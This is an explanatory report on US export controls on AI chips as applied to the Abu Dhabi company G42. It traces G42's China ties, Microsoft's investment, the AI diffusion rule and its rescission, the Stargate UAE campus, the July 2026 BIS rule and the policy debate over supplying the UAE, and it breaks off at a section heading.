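# G42, US export controls on AI chips and the UAE's access to advanced computing

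## How US chip controls came to bear on G42, to May 2025

G42, short for Group 42 Holdings, is an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. The company's plans depend on advanced AI chips designed by American firms, and since 2023 two US administrations have had to decide how many it may have and on what terms. The Biden administration extended a license requirement for the chips to the UAE and pressed G42 to break with its Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration signed a large AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025, and in July 2026 issued a rule letting G42 buy chips without a license until April 6, 2027.

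In August 2024 Reuters listed among G42's owners Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund; the ruling family; and the US private equity firm Silver Lake. *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), by staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes G42 as a firm controlled by the UAE government. G42's subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing and AI infrastructure, and another group company, Khazna, builds and runs data centers. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs MGX, a separate technology investment company that started in 2024 with G42 and Mubadala as founding partners.

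AI developers need specialized chips both to train large models and to run them. A model's behavior depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights. Developers train the model by processing huge quantities of data and adjusting the weights, which for the leading models takes thousands of chips working together for months. Running the finished model requires the same kind of arithmetic for every answer, so a company with many users needs many chips for that too. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design most of the chips that other companies buy for this work, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. US controls still apply because the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign plants make with American technology. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, sells alternative chips, and much of the argument over the UAE concerns the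 possibility of buying those instead.

### How a license works, and why the UAE needed one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods need a license, for which destinations and users. For an AI chip the process runs roughly like this:

1. The seller classifies the product. A chip falls into the top category if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is 4,800 or more, with a lower threshold for especially dense chips. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, the workhorse of AI training in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800.
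2. The seller looks up the destination in the Country Groups, lists in the EAR that sort countries by how favorably BIS treats exports to them.
3. The seller checks the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that trigger a license requirement of their own, and since 2023 a buyer with a Chinese parent company has triggered one for these chips wherever it operates.
4. If a requirement applies and no exception does, the seller applies for a license, naming the end user and the quantity. Officials from several departments review the application against a stated starting point, such as a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial.
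5. BIS refuses the license or grants it, sometimes with conditions. Moving the chips on later, to another country or to another company inside the UAE, can require a fresh license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled these chips in October 2022, in a rule aimed at China. A year later, BIS (2023) extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few countries that also belong to favored groups, effective November 17, 2023. D:5 contains countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The new rule covered the UAE because the country was in D:4, the group for missile technology concerns.

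BIS also set a presumption of approval for buyers outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, so long as they had no parent company there. Under that rule, G42's suppliers could expect approval. But the license requirement still let officials delay shipments or attach conditions, and by late 2023 they had a reason to want that power.

### G42 and China

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pushed G42 to cut ties with Chinese companies such as Huawei, which had supplied its technology infrastructure (summarized in Fortune, 2023). The CIA had also issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. That year the agency sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to work out whether Washington could trust G42 with American technology, according to The Jerusalem Post, citing a later Wall Street Journal investigation.

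On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her to examine whether G42 and thirteen named subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. Citing documents the committee had reviewed, Gallagher alleged that Xiao operated within a large network of Emirati and Chinese companies whose technology supported China's military and its human rights abuses. Xiao had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati spyware developer DarkMatter, and was executive director of a Pegasus subsidiary in Beijing. Gallagher also alleged that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and with BGI, a Chinese genetics company whose subsidiaries BIS had put on the Entity List in March 2023. The letter also covered research ties, including those between Chinese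 universities under US export controls and an Abu Dhabi AI university where Xiao held an executive position.

Most of this evidence shows association, through research partners, suppliers and shared executives. Gallagher warned of a significant risk of diversion, the movement of a controlled item to someone not authorized to have it, but gave no instance of G42 passing a controlled American chip to China. A few weeks earlier, The Wire China, a business publication, had searched corporate records and found further links between G42 and Chinese technology companies. Those links make the association hard to dismiss, but they don't show whether G42 passed controlled chips to China.

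G42 called the allegations "unfounded and irresponsible". It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities and described them as standard practice among global technology companies, Cabral (2024) reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. In the same week, it said its strategy in advanced technology was to align fully with its US partners and not to engage with Chinese companies, according to The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). The two statements are consistent only if G42 was already ending its Chinese partnerships.

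Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 would phase out hardware from Huawei, which, according to Fortune (2023), had supplied it with servers and other data center equipment. In February 2024 he said that G42 had already sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed any physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Even Gallagher welcomed the sale, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). BIS never put G42 on the Entity List.

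In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei which China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two sources said that the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, and it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use. The UAE may have broken no law. G42 rejected what it called "false and defamatory allegations" from sources of questionable motive, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). Even FDD, a Washington think tank that urged the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, treated the report as unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China*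 (2025). If the report is true, the transfer involved software, not American chips, and happened before G42 broke with Huawei. It would still be the only known case in which something of military value went from G42 to China, and it helps explain why the Biden administration pressed so hard. Raimondo reportedly told senior Emirati officials that the terms were "one strike and you're out".

### Microsoft's investment

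On April 15, 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The investment came with a binding assurance agreement on security, which the companies developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to FDD, the Biden administration had held up the deal until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks. According to the Wall Street Journal, Gannon had by then become a channel for Emirati officials to learn what Washington wanted.

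Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a positive development because it pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reported. Staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party saw some of the same benefit but worried that the partnership could become a back door for American technology to reach China. In July 2024 lawmakers asked for a formal intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and military, according to the committee (2024). That same month the UAE called off meetings between G42 and congressional staff. The agreement also put Microsoft in an awkward position, because it made the company something like a guarantor of G42's conduct while Microsoft had $1.5 billion at stake in G42's success.

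### The AI diffusion rule

The Microsoft agreement dealt with only one company. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to set worldwide rules for chip exports with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any destination, but relaxed that requirement to varying degrees, which lawyers grouped into three tiers.

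- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies from these places could generally buy chips there without a license once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **Middle tier:** everyone not in the other two, including the UAE, and also India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland.
- **Bottom tier:** Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, where the existing strict controls stayed in place.

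For a middle-tier country, BIS would presume approval of ordinary licenses until the total for 2025 to 2027 reached a TPP of 790 million, and refuse them after that. The ceiling equals about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each, a figure the law firm Perkins Coie also reached. A government could have the ceiling doubled by giving Washington suitable security assurances.

For a company like G42, though, the country limit mattered less than the allowance it could seek for itself. A data center operator in the UAE could apply to become a "national validated end user", with its own allowance that grew each quarter. Officials confirmed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips under these allowances would not count against the country's limit.

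| Route to chips in the UAE | Limit (TPP) | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One validated local operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated local operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

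To win that status, G42 would have had to pass a review by several departments, meet demanding security standards and disclose its dealings with government and military bodies in China, which were the contentious issue. American cloud companies such as Microsoft could instead have sought a universal authorization to build in the UAE and elsewhere, provided that each kept at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

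BIS set the local operators' allowances to stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It reasoned that every large cluster abroad adds some risk of theft or diversion, even in friendly hands, and that Chinese companies had already used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. BIS expected a worldwide requirement to show officials where the chips were going. It also expected that tight limits on ordinary buyers, with generous ones for verified operators, would give companies a reason to accept security conditions. BIS also conceded that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign companies had large quantities of chips, and that American developers might need big clusters overseas.

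### What happened on May 13, 2025

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule. It argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that demoting dozens of countries to a second tier would have damaged relations with them.

Both complaints have some support in the rule's text. An American cloud company would have had to manage its computing power by country and percentage, and Poland, a NATO ally, was treated the same as the UAE. An older objection appeared in comments on the 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in 2023. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. That objection is weaker against the later rule, which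 would have let a single validated Emirati operator hold the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. Since the limits never took practical effect, nobody can show whether they would have driven buyers to Huawei or reduced smuggling.

In its "rescission" of the AI diffusion rule, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The announcement did not itself remove the rule from the regulations. It also left the license requirements from before 2025 in place, and confusion on this point led BIS to issue guidance a year later, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. In its July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS acknowledged that the worldwide license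 requirement was still in the regulations. It was enforcing that requirement only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the usual exceptions, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

The rule's numerical limits and its route to validated status stopped applying to G42 in May 2025, but the license requirement remained because the UAE was still in Country Group D:4. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that the administration no longer intended to write a replacement rule.

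## The May 2025 agreements, the Stargate UAE campus and the licenses that followed

Two days after BIS announced the end of the AI diffusion rule, Donald Trump joined the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, in Abu Dhabi to unveil a plan for the largest AI campus outside the United States. Exporting the chips to the UAE still required a license, so the plan depended on later US decisions about which companies could receive them and how many.

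### What the two governments agreed

The U.S. Department of Commerce's official account of that day, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a framework between the two governments called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a campus that G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. The UAE committed to stringent measures against diversion. Both governments promised to tighten "know your customer" checks, which identify who is using a data center's computing power, and they reserved that power for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and approved cloud providers. G42 would also lead a consortium investing in AI infrastructure in the UAE, the United States and elsewhere.

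That last promise became more specific over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes a commitment in the May 2025 framework to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, without giving a sum. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a cluster in Abu Dhabi paired with Emirati investment in Stargate, the venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building data centers in the United States. This promise is separate from the UAE's better-known pledge of March 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. The larger pledge helped the UAE's pitch for chips, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

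The chip numbers all come from the press. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report of May 13, 2025 that the two sides were negotiating over more than a million of Nvidia's most advanced chips, with a fifth of them for G42. Later reports settled on up to 500,000 a year, the figure in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A fifth of that would be 100,000 a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives the same number but assigns the chips to "G42 and/or Oracle", which shows that outsiders know these terms only loosely. The other four fifths would presumably go to American companies operating in the UAE.

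In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This commitment goes further than a promise to stop diversion, because G42 could keep every chip locked in its own building and still break the commitment by doing business with Huawei again.

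### The campus and its first phase

The plan called for 5 gigawatts of data center capacity on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. A gigawatt is about what one large nuclear reactor produces. The U.S. Department of Commerce promoted the site's location because nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and a nearby data center can serve them with less delay.

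After the campus was announced, G42 was still negotiating with potential tenants in September 2025. They included Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but G42 had no agreements with them, a person with direct knowledge of the talks said in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). G42 was also considering AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, an American chip designer in which it holds a stake, to supply some of the computing power.

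OpenAI had already committed to the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE. Reuters put its cost at $30 billion, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, estimates $37.9 billion. The partners divided the work as follows:

- **G42** builds the cluster and, by Epoch AI's reading, probably owns the chips.
- **OpenAI** uses the computing power, and under the launch plan operates the cluster together with **Oracle**.
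- **Nvidia** supplies the chips, and **Cisco** the networking and security equipment.
- **SoftBank**, the Japanese investment group, takes part as a partner in the wider Stargate venture.

OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026, but they do not appear to be running. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would start before the end of the year, and Reuters repeated that date in September. But on November 23, 2026, Epoch AI listed the cluster as under construction and projected that it would reach its full 1,000 megawatts in the first quarter of 2028. In an undated satellite analysis, Epoch AI found two partly constructed buildings, no clear evidence of work starting on others, and no computing power in service.

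There is also some doubt about the customer, OpenAI. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had paused plans to lease a huge data center in the UAE after war damaged similar facilities, according to the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (*OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ*, 2026). Days earlier OpenAI had told Reuters that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE, and G42 had said that work on the campus was going as planned. By early November OpenAI had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government uses of AI (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). These agreements show that OpenAI is still involved in the UAE, but not whether it still plans to lease the data center. By then the UAE was also reconsidering the layout of the campus's later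 phases because of Iranian attacks.

### The licenses of autumn 2025

In October 2025, Washington approved the first chip exports to the UAE, worth billions of dollars, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42's own licenses were still stuck in negotiations with the Commerce Department. The company responded that it could safely own the chips as well as house them, citing what a spokesperson called "gold-standard" measures against diversion to China.

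On November 19 the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described the GB300 as Nvidia's most advanced product. G42 (2025) called the approval a shift "from planning to deployment". The Department's statement did not set out the requirements, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested making them public (*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

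Whether 35,000 chips is a lot depends on the comparison and on what counts as a chip. Nvidia sells the GB300 in a rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the parts that do the AI arithmetic, but it also uses the name for a module that joins two GPUs to one ordinary processor. Commerce wrote of "chips", which most naturally means 35,000 GPUs. If officials meant modules, both results below would double.

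Take electricity first. By Nvidia's specifications a full rack draws roughly 140 kilowatts.

- 35,000 GPUs ÷ 72 per rack ≈ 486 racks
- 486 racks × 140 kilowatts ≈ 68 megawatts

That is about a third of the first 200 megawatts, or perhaps 40 to 45 percent if the 200 megawatts also cover cooling and other overheads. In January 2026 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the first deliveries would bring the 200 megawatts online, TNW reported. The November approval could not have filled that capacity by itself, so G42 would have needed more approvals, or chips that an American partner brought in under its own license.

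The second comparison is with the diffusion rule's country limit, a TPP (speed times bit length) of 790 million. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the regulations use the one that gives the highest TPP. For the GB300 that is 4-bit arithmetic, at about 15,000 trillion operations a second.

- 15,000 × 4 = a TPP of 60,000 per GPU
- 60,000 × 35,000 GPUs = 2.1 billion
- 2.1 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 2.7

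This approval for one company was nearly three times what the Biden administration would have let the whole UAE buy through ordinary licenses in three years. Measured by 16-bit arithmetic, which many developers still use for training, the multiple falls to about 1.8. The comparison makes the old rule look stricter than it was, because G42 could have applied under it for a separate allowance as a validated operator. The 2.1 billion is more than three times that allowance in early 2025, but only about two fifths of the 5.06 billion planned for 2027. If the reported 500,000 chips a year were all GB300s, a single year's supply would come to 30 billion, or 38 times the country limit.

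G42 still needed permission for any chips beyond the 35,000. US and UAE officials met on March 26, 2026, and the State Department afterwards repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also acknowledged G42's progress on the Regulated Technology Environment, the company's compliance system for American chips.

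### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced this case-by-case licensing with a list of approved buyers. It took three legal steps to get there.

First, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3, for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and D:4, for missile technology. It added the country to A:5, a favored group that also includes South Korea, India and European states. BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's status as a major US defense partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

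By itself, that move would have exempted nearly every buyer in the UAE from the chip license requirement, which applied there through D:4. So in the second step BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name. For the most powerful chips, it announced in the Federal Register that it would continue to enforce in the UAE the worldwide requirement left over from the diffusion rule, which the same administration had promised to rescind. For a less powerful class of chips, it added the UAE to the regulation alongside the D groups. As a result, the UAE is the only A:5 country where BIS enforces a license requirement for AI chips on every buyer by default.

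The third step was an exemption under which a seller needs no license if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all the end users are on the approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Some listed entities may also receive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception that covers certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment.

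| Class | Who belongs to it | AI chips without a license | Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | UAE agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Emirati AI companies | G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| American companies | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

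The government class excludes state-owned companies and the contractors and grantees of government agencies. Anyone else can ask BIS to be added to the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The procedure does not mention the Defense Department.

The November 2025 approval capped the quantity and set conditions, whereas G42's entry on the list carries no quantity limit or security terms of its own. Any such terms would have to come from the May 2025 framework or from separate undertakings. The general prohibitions in Part 744 of the EAR still apply, so a seller needs a license where those rules restrict the end use or end user.

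Four imaginary orders show where the lines fall.

G42 orders 10,000 GB300s for its own data center in Abu Dhabi. It is on the list as both consignee and end user, so Nvidia can ship without a license until April 6, 2027. If G42 passed the servers on to a company outside the list, the exemption would not apply, because every end user has to qualify.

OpenAI orders the same chips through an Emirati subsidiary, and the exemption covering that subsidiary has no end date. But Epoch AI thinks G42 likely buys and owns the chips at Stargate UAE. If so, G42 is probably the consignee, and new shipments to the site would need a license once G42's entry expired, even if OpenAI were the only user. OpenAI or Oracle could avoid the license requirement by taking delivery themselves, but that would mean rewriting the deal.

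MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is not on the list and must apply for a license. But BIS stated in the rule that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. The rule does not explain why BIS singled out MGX, and the decision has drawn criticism.

An unlisted Emirati firm, such as a private hospital group, still needs a license, as it did before July 10, and gets no such promise. The same is true of a state-owned oil company. The UAE's armed forces can now buy the chips without a license.

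### April 6, 2027

G42's exemption lasts 270 days from the date of the rule. In the introduction to the rule, BIS said that if the two Emirati companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean very different things. G42 could set up a Delaware parent company within days and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge. It could move its headquarters, which would match BIS's description of the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered". Or it could sell a majority of its shares to Americans, the only one of these changes that would guarantee American ownership.

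The legal text is also stricter than the introduction. Under a note to the list, the authorization "shall automatically expire" on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American by then. On a strict reading, G42 could restructure itself completely and still need BIS to act before the deadline.

Within days of the rule, The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September, according to TNW, Bloomberg had reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that setting up a new entity in the United States was another option. Nobody had made a final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it does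 not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions.

A majority sale would be a much bigger step than the investments G42 has already taken from Microsoft and Silver Lake, and it is hard to picture Abu Dhabi giving up control of its leading AI company to meet a condition that BIS has not defined. G42 can ask to stay on the list as an Emirati company, with a decision due in 30 days, and the procedure does not require a new approval to carry an end date. The rule therefore does not support TNW's argument that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew. G42 can also go back to applying for ordinary licenses, as it did in 2025. The expiry applies to new shipments and transfers, and the rule does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received, so the company has a good reason to take delivery of as many as it can before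 April.

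## Whether the United States should supply the chips: the opposing cases

G42 won its exemption after more than a year of argument in Washington over whether Abu Dhabi should have the chips. Some want to sell to the Gulf broadly and soon. Others would sell only on conditions Washington can enforce, or would keep the largest clusters in the United States and close democratic allies. The camps overlap, and some analysts who would rather not build in the Gulf have also written about how to build there more safely.

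### Selling broadly

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time of the May 2025 agreements, argued that the sales would "cement American technology as the global standard" (quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank). By this reasoning, a country that builds its data centers around Nvidia's chips will train its engineers on Nvidia's software and then buy the next generation of chips too, so whoever sells first has a lasting advantage. Sacks said he was "genuinely perplexed" that any China hawk could object. He thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion, because AI servers are bulky and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", The National (2025) reported.

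Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the revenue the company lost to export controls could have gone into American jobs and innovation, according to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the side with the most computing power will win. He argues that the United States should add its partners' capacity to its own, and that American companies can also use the Gulf as a base for serving customers in Asia and Africa. The UAE's AI minister also wants his country to serve others, as "the country that provides solutions" to those that cannot develop their own, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

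Officials on both sides also present the UAE as a partner that has earned access. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised G42's security framework before a House committee, calling it a pilot.

### Selling on conditions

Analysts who accept the sales but want more for them start from the UAE's lack of alternatives. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks. Lawfare published a more specific list of what Washington could demand:

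- **Limits on investment in Chinese chip and AI companies.** G42 sold its Chinese holdings, but control of them passed to another investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also controls.
- **American cloud services in place of Chinese ones.** TAMM, an Emirati government platform, relied on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud.
- **A break with Chinese suppliers** by any company that receives the chips.
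- **Emirati money for American priorities,** including data centers in the United States and cloud projects in poorer countries, on the model of Microsoft and G42's investment in Kenya.

The wording of such conditions matters, as the first item shows, because a promise that binds only G42 leaves Sheikh Tahnoon free to hold the same Chinese investments through another company.

*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, calls for formal oversight and a single international framework in place of separate deals. Soliman objects to a slow process on the grounds that an advanced chip is soon overtaken by the next generation, so delays reduce the return on it. But he also calls for public security requirements, which puts him fairly close to those who want conditions.

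### Keeping the largest clusters at home

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warned the United States against replacing its dependence on the region's oil with dependence on the region's data centers. Soon afterwards, an unnamed administration official raised the possibility that "the most powerful A.I. training facility in 2029" would be in the UAE, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

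Members of both parties share the worry. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the May 2025 agreement could "undermine building the AI future in America". Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their products to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) counts the UAE among those countries and records that the Senate passed an earlier version of the act in October 2025, as part of the annual defense bill.

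In November 2026, Schumer pressed Congress to pass other chip-control bills, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for export controls in that year's defense bill (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Lawmakers had a new opening because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job in a scandal over his private life that involved a suspected Chinese spy. By December 1 he was back as chief executive and facing questions in Congress about chip exports (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces US lawmakers over China links and chip exports*, 2026).

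Chris McGuire, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, warned after the July 2026 rule that the UAE would become one of the world's most important computing hubs and "a backdoor for China", The Edge Singapore reported. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, raises a different concern, that Gulf monarchies could themselves use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war. Conditions aimed at China don't address that risk, and the July rule lets the UAE's armed forces buy the chips without a license.

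Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia wants to sell chips. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, supported the AI diffusion rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries. Elon Musk reportedly opposed the UAE deal because he thought it favored OpenAI over his own company, xAI.

### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

The administration partly justified the May 2025 deals by arguing that if the United States did not sell AI chips to the Middle East, China would. Based on production figures at the time, China could not have supplied them at a similar scale. Public reporting cited by Just Security put output of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip at about 200,000 in 2024. The forecast for 2025 was about 300,000 910Bs, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. The UAE was reportedly to get up to 500,000 American chips a year, which was more than Huawei's total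 forecast output for 2025, and Huawei also had customers in China to supply.

The gap is much wider in computing power. By commonly cited specifications, a 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a 910C about 780 trillion and Nvidia's GB300 about 2,500 trillion. In trillions of operations a second:

- Huawei's forecast output for 2025: (300,000 × 320) + (100,000 × 780) = 174 million
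- One year of the UAE's reported supply, if all GB300s: 500,000 × 2,500 = 1.25 billion

Huawei's output for the whole year equals about 14 percent of the Emirati supply, and its exports were even smaller. In May 2025, Malaysia announced a deployment of 3,000 Huawei AI chips, which would have been the first outside China.

Those forecasts could have been too low, since Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can move production from smartphone processors to AI chips. They are also of little use for judging what Huawei could offer in 2027 or later. Sacks allowed for later competition when he argued for establishing American technology "before our competitors can catch up". His case for locking customers in early can be right even if Huawei had almost nothing to sell in 2025. But such a limited supply does weaken the claim that Washington had to agree quickly, or without conditions, to stop Huawei from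 building the campus.

The case for the deals is stronger for software, cloud services and small systems. After the Biden administration extended its controls to the Gulf in 2023, Chinese companies offered AI platforms there with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw*. Beijing could also try to win over governments with small clusters of Huawei chips running Chinese models such as DeepSeek. But an Emirati ministry can replace a Chinese cloud provider with an American one without a 5-gigawatt campus, so Chinese competition is a reason for some sales to the UAE but doesn't determine how large they should be.

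### Does the campus take data centers away from the United States?

Sacks promised that Emirati money would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE". In the July 2026 rule, BIS likewise asserted that the UAE's access would not compromise construction in the United States, but it did not explain how it would ensure this.

A campus in Abu Dhabi gives American developers capacity they would not otherwise have if they are short of electricity, building permits or capital. If the shortage is of chips, the campus mostly moves capacity abroad. For example, if Nvidia could supply American developers with a million chips in a year and 400,000 went to Abu Dhabi, 600,000 would be left for the United States, however much Emirati money was available for data centers. McGuire thinks chips are the bottleneck, and warned that the July rule would worsen "the already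 extreme supply shortage for AI chips in the US".

Sacks partly answered this too, saying that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute". The reported split gave them four fifths of the chips. Those chips would still serve American companies from Abu Dhabi, so the loss would be more of location and legal control than of computing power. But the July rule does not enforce that split, because G42's exemption has no quantity limit.

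Just Security also published a political objection, that companies able to build in the Gulf have less reason to press for faster permits and more power plants at home. Washington could require cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, as the diffusion rule would have done, or release chips to the Gulf in stages as American construction keeps pace, but the July rule did neither.

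The campus does not appear to be running yet, so it has displaced very little. At full size, it could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than all the other major projects announced by mid-2025. Emirati capital also does not have to go to the United States. MGX has invested in a data center near Paris for Mistral, the French AI company.

### Who gains leverage once the chips are installed

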